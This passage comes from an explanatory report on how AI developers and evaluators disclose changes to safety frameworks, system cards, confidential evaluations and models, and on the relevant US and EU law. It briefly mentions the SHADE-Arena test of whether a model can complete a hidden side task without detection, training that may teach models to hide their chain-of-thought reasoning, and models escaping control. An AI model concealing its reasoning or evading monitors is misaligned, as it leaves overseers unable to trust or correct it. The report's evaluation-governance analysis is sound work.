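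Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. On the same sample of changes, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, modestly below the 58% from Zhu's codes. The lenient rate has been less stable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. A fair summary is that developers did not clearly explain more than half of the material changes, and that the share they left out completely is much less certain.

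The study also has no comparison group, so it does not show whether AI developers are worse at this than, for example, banks revising their terms and conditions.

The most important limit for evaluation reports is that Zhu excluded system cards, so his figures do not measure how often developers change test results or risk judgements without telling readers. The rate for system cards could well be lower, because developers usually revise a card in small steps, while a new version of a framework may be almost a complete rewrite. Someone could measure this rate by applying the same method to archived system cards, tracking results, test conditions and risk judgements instead of commitments. Zhu uses his findings to criticise disclosure laws in California and the European Union, an argument that applies to frameworks.

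### When the report stays the same and the model changes

An outsider who confirms that a report has not changed since its release can still be misled by it if the developer has changed the model. Most customers use an AI model through an API, a connection over which they send requests to the developer's servers. The developer can replace the model, or change its instructions and safety filters, while keeping the same name.

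Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, published a scorecard in August of what nine companies disclose about such changes. They asked 29 questions about matters such as version numbers, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 44%, and the highest totals were OpenAI's 23 points out of 37 and Cohere's 22 out of 35. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

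| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models version names or dates | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Lets customers choose a fixed version, and documents this | 5 |
| Names the exact version that it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one in the evaluation | 0 |

In the GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which results, if any, came from "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers can request. Anthropic is the only company that names the tested version. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, it says it ran the evaluations on the final released model. But as with Opus 4.6, it took some dangerous-capability scores from several internal versions, so those scores do not describe the model customers use.

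A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's documentation records that "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over 19 months. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but they mostly use it for new models and prices. Only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing models.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. The numerical precision at which a host runs a model can also affect the answers. Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model, but the other six hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined do not.

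One of those hosts, Replicate, shows how a company could tie a model to its evaluation. It identifies each model version by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with the results, and a customer can later request exactly that version. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the lack of such a link elsewhere is not a technical problem. A customer who receives only the model's answers over the internet must still trust Replicate to some extent, because they cannot compute the hash of the files on its server.

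The scorecard measures disclosure, so it does not show how often companies change a model without telling anyone. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the companies. At least one suspected case of an undisclosed change is well documented. According to Gallagher, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 in February 2026, and it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. The Midas Project inferred that customers had been using the new model all along, which would mean that the safety evaluations Google cited were of the old one. The timing is consistent with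 that inference but does not prove it.

Outsiders can look for changes by asking a model the same questions repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system they built that repeatedly questions models about more than 400 social issues and records which ones they refuse to discuss. They tested models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and report that the system can detect unannounced changes to the companies' policies. Repeated questioning can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether the company altered the model, its instructions or a filter.

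Repeating a developer's safety tests is harder, partly for legal reasons. Six of the nine companies forbid benchmarking in their terms of service or restrict competitive uses in ways that might cover it. Cohere has one of the best scores for disclosure, yet its terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. Without such protection, someone who checks whether a published evaluation still describes the model may be breaking their contract with the developer.

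## Disclosing changes to confidential evaluations

When a publisher changes a passage it never released, outsiders cannot compare the two versions. The publisher can still describe the change, but how much it can say depends on why the passage is secret. An evaluator that labels everything "confidential" will probably withhold details it could disclose without breaking a rule or causing harm.

### Five reasons for secrecy

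Governments classify information when an official decides that its release would damage national security. Disclosing it without permission can be a crime, so the evaluator needs approval from the agency that classified it to publish even a short log entry. US agencies normally mark each paragraph of a classified document with its classification level, which makes the publishable parts easier to find. US rules forbid officials to classify something merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, although outsiders can rarely check whether officials follow them.

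Some details are dangerous to publish even though they aren't classified, such as an account of how a model helped with a difficult step in making a pathogen. The danger doesn't fade much with time, so a promise to publish later is of little use. But almost all of the danger comes from the technical detail, and an attacker would learn very little from the date of a change, its direction or the resulting judgement.

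Test questions lose their value once they are public because developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Only the questions and answers need protection. An evaluator that drops four of 120 questions because the answer key was wrong can publish the number dropped, the reason, and the old and new scores. When it retires the test, it can publish the questions too.

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. An evaluator usually learns trade secrets under a nondisclosure agreement, so the developer must agree before they are published. Most of these secrets lose value as newer models come out, so a developer might accept publication after a year or two.

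Governments protect officials' internal deliberation, including drafts and advice, so that staff can speak frankly and change their minds. Protecting deliberation is the weakest reason for keeping a change out of a log, because the entry needs only the changed text, the office responsible and the reason, not the argument that led to the change.

The evaluator can nearly always name the category of secrecy. The table shows what else it can usually release.

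| Reason for secrecy | Fact and date of the change | Size of the change | Office responsible | Whether the conclusion moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | If the classifying agency agrees | Rarely | If the agency agrees | If the agency agrees |
| Weapon or attack details | Yes | Direction, and often the size | Yes | Yes |
| Test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade secrets | Yes | Often only the direction | Yes | Yes |
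| Internal deliberation | Yes, once the report is out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most to readers, and developers sometimes disclose that a conclusion has changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in a 2026 risk report, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" and that the increase reflected uncertainty. Readers could follow that change without seeing any confidential evidence.

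### How a log can reveal the secret

Readers may still be able to calculate a secret number that an entry omits. Suppose an evaluator publishes a model's average score on five tests as 62%. It then withdraws the biology result for security reasons and replaces the average with one for the other four tests, 58%. The five scores add up to 310 and the remaining four to 232, so the secret biology score was 78%. The evaluator should have withdrawn the average as well, or changed something else in it before publishing a new one.

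A denial can also reveal a secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". If an institute states that nine of its reports contain no classified edits and declines to comment on the tenth, readers will conclude that the tenth contains some. US agencies handle this by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist, which is known as a Glomar response. They try to give the same answer whether or not the records exist. An evaluator could likewise include the same standard sentence about classified edits in every report.

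Dates can also reveal confidential information. METR's list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive information in calendar events, because the office's room displays show the event names. A public log entry dated the day after a developer discovers a security breach could be just as revealing. The public log can often give only the month, provided that the private log has the exact date.

A redacted file can still contain the text it is meant to hide. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black boxes over several passages. Reporters copied the text from under the boxes and learned that Manafort had shared polling data with a Russian associate. Even when a passage is properly deleted, the length of the gap can reveal what it said, for instance if only one of three company names would fit.

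Before publishing a log, the evaluator should give it and every public version of the report to a colleague who doesn't know the confidential information, and ask them to try to work it out. The people who wrote the log entry will find it hard to judge whether it reveals that information, because they already know it.

### Marked redactions

The simplest way to handle a confidential passage is to delete it, mark the place and give a reason. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, does this with footnotes. Anthropic says it redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. A typical footnote reads "Some content redacted here for intellectual property protection."

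These marks show where text is missing and roughly why, but not how much. Readers may also be able to guess what was removed from where a mark appears. One comes just after Anthropic's discussion of how far Mythos Preview's capabilities exceed those of the previous model, so a competitor might guess that the missing text is about how Anthropic achieved the improvement.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 gives readers even less information. One line in its table of contents reads "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix exists but not what it is about. A better redaction notice would give the general subject, the reason for the redaction, the approximate length and whether the passage affects a conclusion. For example, an evaluator could write "about half a page on training methods, removed as a trade secret; supports the conclusion in this section".

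The log should also cover changes to redactions between versions. If a developer includes a paragraph in the first version and removes it from the second, the entry should describe the removal as a new redaction. The old paragraph may survive in archived copies, but readers of the new version need to know that the developer now considers it secret.

METR found no specific redactions to comment on in the February report's section on automated research, but the section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A developer can therefore mark every redaction and still leave most of its evidence unpublished.

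### A public version beside the full one

GAO often writes two versions of its report when an audit involves classified or sensitive information. The audited agency reviews the full version and identifies what the public should not see. GAO then prepares a public version, in which it typically explains that a fuller version exists, what kind of information it left out, and that both versions have the same objectives and methods.

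For example, government inspectors covertly test American airport security by trying to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. GAO issued a classified report on these tests in January 2019 and a public version in April. The public version does not describe the weaknesses that the tests exposed, but it reveals that inspectors had submitted nine of them since 2015 to the Transportation Security Administration's formal process for fixing such problems, and that the agency had not formally resolved any by September 2018. Voters can see from this that the process was not working, and the details are of almost no use to terrorists.

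Issuing both a restricted full report and a public summary, as GAO does, is stronger than marking deletions because members of Congress with access can compare the two versions. If the summary were much less critical than the full report, those members could tell. An AI evaluator needs a similar audience for its full report, such as a legislative committee, that doesn't depend on the developer.

The full report and the public summary each need a version number, and an evaluator who corrects one should check the other. Otherwise, the evaluator might lower a score in the full report and leave the summary based on the old one.

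UK AISI withholds detail in a different way. In an early account of its approach, it said it would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests, and would publish only selected results. In May 2024, it reported on five models under colour names such as "Purple" and "Green", and said that several had answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

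UK AISI published scores for models under code names such as "Purple". The scores were useful evidence about the technology, but readers could not connect them to products. If UK AISI had later corrected the score for "Purple", readers would not have known which developer benefited. UK AISI named the models in its 2026 posts on GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.2, so a correction to those posts would be easier to interpret.

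### An independent reader who sees both

An outsider who has read the secret text can tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. The first such review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the full text and the redacted one, and asked it to comment publicly on four matters:

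- how much Anthropic had redacted, and what kind of information
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

METR described the redactions as relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and the status of some internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that nothing else was missing.

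METR also got Anthropic to disclose more. Part of the case for low risk was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and the evidence for this was secret. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final report states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay secret. It identified this and some details about Opus 4.1 as the only redactions material to its assessment, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so it relied on Anthropic for the figure.

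In the same review, METR recorded a change to the confidential evidence. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering, and training that penalises bad reasoning may teach the model to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of such training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR published an account of these events and its questions, but not Anthropic's written answers. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes.

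The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for "public safety reasons". METR thought all five were justified, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also thought that one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the "public safety" label should have mentioned operational security too. METR could make these small complaints only because it had read the redacted text.

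After seeing confidential evidence, METR labelled some of its criticisms "Issue resolved by private correspondence". It described each original criticism and explained that Anthropic's answer had resolved it. For instance, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models did. Anthropic privately explained the cause, and METR dropped the criticism. Readers can see what METR had doubted and that it no longer does, even though the cause remains confidential.

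METR disclosed the direction of an error without its size. Anthropic had published the model's results on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without getting caught. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR published this and said it was slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can take both points into account without knowing the corrected score.

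Anthropic reviewed METR's review before publication, and METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in size and training. METR disclosed the subject of the edit and said the missing information was not essential to any major conclusion. The published version still makes clear the criticism that these differences may be large enough to make good behaviour by Opus 4.5 weak evidence about Opus 4.6.

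The developer could also change its report after the reviewer has finished. METR promised to update its review of the Opus 4.6 report if a later public version materially affected its opinions. A reviewer should also publish the hash of each file it read, so that people can tell whether the review applies to the copy they have.

### Who chooses the independent reader

METR's access depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A standing rule requiring outside review would be more reliable. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a third party to review a report if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and if Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore decides whether its own redactions are extensive enough to require a review.

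Version 3.2, from April 2026, reduced this problem. It let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewer, as the company explains in its account of the changes. The trust is part of Anthropic's governance, so it is not fully independent, but it has less reason than the product teams to avoid a critical review.

Webull, an investment site, reported that the updated policy also requires Anthropic to disclose any redactions and lets it divide the secret material among several reviewers. Dividing it would limit the damage from a leak and let a biologist review the biology. But if no reviewer reads everything, they may all miss a contradiction between two sections, so at least one person outside the company should see the whole text.

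Expert reviewers are needed most in biology and chemistry, where developers publish the least detail. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, complains that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its confidential evidence on that model's chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic's case relied largely on subjective evidence. The post argues that a third party with full access could publish its conclusions without the data, and cites as an example a report by the biosecurity group SecureBio on an earlier Anthropic risk report.

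A company's own staff can provide a further check. Anthropic (2025) let its technical employees read the redacted text of its pilot report, and any of them could have objected to a misleading deletion. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has also published a review by an instance of Claude Mythos 5, which it gave access to internal messages, documents and code. The model may have had broader access than any outsider, but its review cannot replace an independent one because Anthropic made the model and set its task.

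### A hash now and a release date later

With an independent reader, the public still has to trust somebody. A hash can eventually let people check for themselves, if the evaluator publishes it now and releases the secret text later:

1. The evaluator adds a long random string to the secret text and saves the result as a file.
2. It publishes the file's hash and the date.
3. It keeps the file, and gives a sealed copy to an outside body.
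4. On release, it publishes the whole file. Anyone can compute the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

The random string is essential when the secret is short. If the file contained only "56%", an outsider could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a random string of 32 characters makes this kind of guessing infeasible.

When security researchers discover a software flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed, they sometimes publish a hash of their findings. This lets them prove later what they knew without helping criminals in the meantime. An evaluator could do the same with a draft that a developer or department wants to change.

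But a hash is of little use if the evaluator never releases the text. The strongest arrangement combines the hash with a fixed release date, which the evaluator sets before anyone knows whether the contents will be embarrassing. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix one. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, the team publishes the details. Manufacturers complain about the pressure, but they can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

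For AI evaluations, the outside body holding the sealed copy could publish it on the agreed date unless the evaluator obtained an extension and gave a public reason. A one-year delay might suit trade secrets, and the body could publish test questions when the evaluator retires the test. Instructions that would help someone make a weapon shouldn't have a fixed date, because they may be just as dangerous in ten years, so the independent reader remains the best option for those.

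### Freedom of information law

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act covers CAISI, but not METR, the developers or GAO, which belongs to Congress. Britain has a similar act, which applies to UK AISI because the institute is part of a government department. In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents held by the European Commission, including its AI Office. Each law has exemptions that roughly match the reasons for secrecy.

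| Reason for secrecy | US FOIA | UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | EU Regulation 1049/2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information or national security | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 | Article 4(1)(a) |
| Details that could endanger people | No general exemption | Section 38 | Article 4(1)(a), for public security |
| Trade secrets and commercial information | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Article 4(2) |
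| Drafts and internal advice | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Article 4(3) |

The gap in the second row became clear in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that an exemption for internal personnel rules covered only matters such as hiring and staff relations. The US Navy had cited the exemption to withhold data on explosives stored at a base in Washington state. The Court suggested that the Navy could classify the data or look for another exemption. A US institute with dangerous but unclassified biology results may face the same choice, which gives it a reason to classify more than it otherwise would.

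In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information can be confidential under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer that hands over everything under such an assurance may therefore protect even details of little commercial value.

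Exemption 5 is the main obstacle for anyone seeking an edit history, because it protects drafts and internal advice for up to 25 years. For example, in 2013, staff at two federal wildlife agencies drafted opinions that a proposed regulation on industrial cooling systems would probably jeopardise protected species. Their superiors did not adopt the drafts. The Environmental Protection Agency then changed its proposal, and the final opinion in 2014 found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for the drafts. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the exemption protected them, because the agencies had never treated them as their final view.

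An AI institute could use the same argument to withhold a draft that called a model dangerous. But Exemption 5 permits secrecy without requiring it, so the institute could also choose to publish the draft. Other laws do forbid it to release trade secrets and classified information.

FOIA also has a rule that would suit a voluntary log. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. They must also mark how much they deleted and under which exemption, unless the mark would cause harm. Since 2016, they have generally had to foresee actual harm from a release before using an exemption.

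British and European officials often have to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. In Britain, they must do this under sections 24, 35, 36, 38 and 43 of the Freedom of Information Act. Once ministers have decided a policy, section 35 no longer protects the statistics that informed the decision as policy work, which might help someone seeking evaluation scores. The European Commission must release commercial information and internal advice if an overriding public interest requires it, but it does not weigh the public interest when disclosure would harm public security.

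These laws help most when a requester already knows that a document exists. They are also slow, as the lawsuit over the US testing framework showed, so an evaluator that wants readers to trust a new report can't rely on them for disclosure.

### A secret biology score and a changed judgement

In this invented case, a government institute gives a model 50 tasks that involve finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The institute thinks a model that scores above 60% could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The tasks, the model's score and the 60% threshold are secret.

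In the draft of March 3, the model completed 32 tasks, or 64%, and the institute concluded that it had crossed the threshold. The developer's research team questioned the marking. Two biologists at the institute then rejected four answers, which lowered the score to 28 tasks, or 56%. In the final report of March 24, the institute concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

A log entry with only the words "biology section updated after technical review" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the institute had reversed its main finding. The institute can publish much more than that without revealing confidential information.

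| Item | Private log | Public entry |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 3 and March 24 | The same |
| Judgement | From "crossed" to "not crossed" | The same |
| Score | From 64% to 56% | "The score fell" |
| Cause | The four answers and the biologists' comments | "Our biologists rejected some answers that we had first marked correct" |
| Who asked | A named researcher at the developer | The developer's research team |
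| Who approved | A named official | The institute's head of biology testing |
| Reason for secrecy | The tasks could help an attacker, and the test is still in use | The same |
| Later checks | Both drafts, with their random strings | Their hashes, and a review date of September 24 |

The public entry should also state how close the result was to the threshold. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 7 percentage points, and both scores were within 4 points of the threshold. The institute should therefore write that the score was close to the threshold in both versions and that the test could not reliably show which side the model was on. This statement is more useful than either score, and it reveals no number as long as the threshold is secret.

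If the 60% threshold were public, the institute would have to be more careful, because publishing an 8-point fall would reveal that the first score was between 60% and 68% and the second between 52% and 60%. The institute might reasonably decide that this was acceptable, since knowing an approximate score would not help anyone learn biology. An independent reader should ask whether the score needs to be secret or only the tasks.

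The independent reader should also check that the biologists re-marked the 18 failures by the same standard as the 32 successes. The reader can report whether they did without describing any of the tasks.

By September 24, the institute may be willing to release the scores but not the tasks. Nobody can check part of a draft against a hash of the whole, so the institute should hash the scores and the tasks separately in March, each with its own random string.

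## What the law requires of developers

Comment logs and published hashes are voluntary, but the largest AI developers have legal duties when they revise their safety documents. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Many leading developers have signed the European Union's code of practice, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of developers from 2028. Most of the duties on revision apply to safety frameworks, so developers have much more freedom in how they handle a mistake in a published test result.

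### California's SB 53

The law's full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its strictest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define this term. The law also does not require a list of changes, so a developer could comply by publishing a 40-page framework with a page of reasons, leaving readers to find the changes themselves.

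Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong thing for the law to require, because it explains why a framework changed but not necessarily what changed. He would require a list of every material change to a commitment, stating whether each change strengthens or weakens it. In his sample, developers did not clearly explain 60% of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% of those in five revisions afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

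When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report by the release date. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information counts as the report. The law does not require the developer to update the report later or correct mistakes in it. The only provision on amending earlier reports concerns safety incidents, and it allows amended reports but does not require them.

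The rule also leaves out most of a system card, because it covers only catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The duty to report results would therefore not cover the mathematics and hallucination scores that OpenAI changed in its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

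A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake on release day is not a violation. Once a developer knows a figure is wrong, repeating it in a new document would be much harder to defend. It is less clear whether leaving the old document online counts as making the statement again.

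California lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule does not cover text that a developer replaces because it was wrong, so a company could be free to delete the only copy of a score it had published and then changed.

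### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not follow the code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act.

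The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains the rules on revision and applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Whenever a signatory updates its framework, it must add a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. It must also give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The changelog rule applies to every update, unlike California's 30-day rule, which applies only to material changes.

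The code also requires developers to send the AI Office a Model Report, a detailed account of a model's risks and safeguards, by the time the model reaches the market. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how the developer scored them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more examples. The examples give the office a way to check the scoring that readers of an ordinary system card usually lack.

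A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for calling the model's risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include a serious incident, a material change in what the model can do, and developments suggesting that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The developer has a "reasonable" time to complete the update, but if a deliberate change to the model made the update necessary, it must finish before releasing that change. It must also redo its full risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that still hold. Because an update is a lot of work, the developer has a reason to decide that a mistake was not serious enough to need one.

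The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", but the code does not require them to publish the full reports. A developer could correct a figure in its confidential report and leave the old one in its public system card.

The code requires signatories to include any available reports from independent evaluators in their Model Reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and to let the evaluators control publication. Signatories do not have to endorse the evaluators' reports. California requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the summary need not mention any changes the developer requested to their reports.

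AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* contains a commitment to keep basic technical documentation up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a minimum retention period of 10 years after the model's release. A separate safety chapter covers descriptions of safety evaluations for the riskiest models.

The table compares the duties for each document.

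| | California framework | California transparency report | EU framework | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Material modification | New or substantially modified model | Any update | Serious doubt about the case for acceptable risk; also every six months for top models, with exceptions |
| What the developer must supply | New text and a justification | Summary of risk assessments and results | New text, and how and why it changed | Updated assessment, and how and why the report changed |
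| Who receives it | The public | The public | AI Office; a public summary if necessary | AI Office; a public summary if necessary |
| Deadline | 30 days | By release | Five business days after confirming the update | Five business days after confirming the update |
| Redactions | Allowed, with the nature and reason stated | Allowed, with the nature and reason stated | None in the AI Office's copy | In the AI Office's copy, only where national security law requires them |
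| Old or unredacted text | Redacted information kept for five years | Redacted information kept for five years | AI Office receives each version | AI Office receives each version |

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended version closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. They must update it every year, or sooner after a material modification, and publish a transparency report before they release a new or modified frontier model.

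The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came much closer to requiring an edit history. It required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records and dates of every revision, until five years after they stopped deploying the model. California's law has no equivalent, so if New York's final act follows California on this point too, it no longer includes that requirement.

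New York may find it easier than California to fill gaps in its rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that power extends far enough, the office could define "material modification" or specify how a developer should correct a report. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions in that state's law every year, but those definitions determine only which models and developers the law applies to.

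Illinois's audits could reveal changes that outsiders cannot see, such as a result a developer removed before publication. But an auditor in 2028 can compare only the versions the developer has kept, so a developer that wants its record to hold up in an audit should start saving drafts now.

### Lowering a dangerous-capability score

Suppose a large developer releases a model on March 1, 2027. Its system card reports that the model correctly answered 30 of 60 questions about growing dangerous viruses, or 50%. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 45%. On May 1, its staff discover that the grading software had marked six wrong answers as correct. The corrected score is 24 of 60, or 40%, which is below the threshold.

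Under California law, the developer met its reporting duty on March 1. It has not released a new or modified model, so it does not have to publish a new report, and it has not changed its framework, so the 30-day rule does not apply. It could replace 50% with 40% in the card without adding a note. The ban on misleading statements still applies to the new figure, and the developer might breach that ban by presenting 40% as fully corrected if staff had re-marked only the 30 successes.

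State officials might learn of the correction even if the public does not. By default, a large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If the virus test was part of such an assessment, the next summary could include the new score, but California's public records law does not cover these summaries.

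In the European Union, the developer could reasonably conclude that it need not update its Model Report, because a lower score makes the model look safer and so does not obviously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the same faulty software had graded the developer's other safety tests, because the whole assessment might then be unreliable.

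The six-month update might not include the correction either. Developers must provide it only for their most capable models. They can skip it if a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, and correcting the marking does not change any of these.

If the developer does update the report, it must explain the correction in the changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. The AI Office could then compare the two versions. The five sample answers would be a weak check on the marking, because five answers drawn at random from the 60 would have only a 42% chance of including any of the six that were wrongly accepted. The AI Office should therefore ask for all six.

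New York's duties to update a framework and publish a transparency report would not apply, because the correction changes neither the framework nor the model. In Illinois, the first audits would come at least eight months after the correction.

The outcome in Europe could be different if the developer had found six correct answers that the software had rejected, raising the score to 60%. If the higher score undermined the case for acceptable risk, the developer would have to update its Model Report. California would still not require a new transparency report. The main legal constraints there would be the ban on misleading statements and the penalties for failing to add any stronger safeguards that the framework required at 60%.

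The developer might also use the lower score to justify removing the extra safeguards. In Europe, if its case for acceptable risk relied on those safeguards, it would probably have to complete a new assessment before removing them. In California, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the new version counted as "substantially modified", and the developer's framework must describe how it decides that.

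Abraham and Bucknall criticise governance rules for using words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly stating when a developer must disclose a change or retest the model. They propose triggers based on changes in a model's capabilities, behaviour or components. Those triggers would help with the removed safeguards, but not with the corrected score, because the model itself did not change in that case. A law would need a separate trigger for corrections, such as one that applies when a corrected result moves a model across a threshold.

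### Anthropic's compliance framework

According to Zhu, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, in which it promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. That is more than the law requires, but readers can learn little from the entries because the earlier versions have been withdrawn.

Anthropic recorded in its March 2, 2026 entry that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It did not give the old or new tiers, or state whether the change made any of them easier to reach. On June 8, the day before it released the Claude Mythos 5 card, it recorded a revision to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The definitions in the Opus 4.8 card come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers cannot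 check whether the compliance framework used the same words.

A developer that keeps two frameworks can also update them at different times. Anthropic published version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy on July 8 but did not revise a threshold in the compliance framework to match it until July 24. For 16 days, the two documents apparently contained different thresholds for AI that automates research. A developer with two frameworks should state which one applies when they differ.

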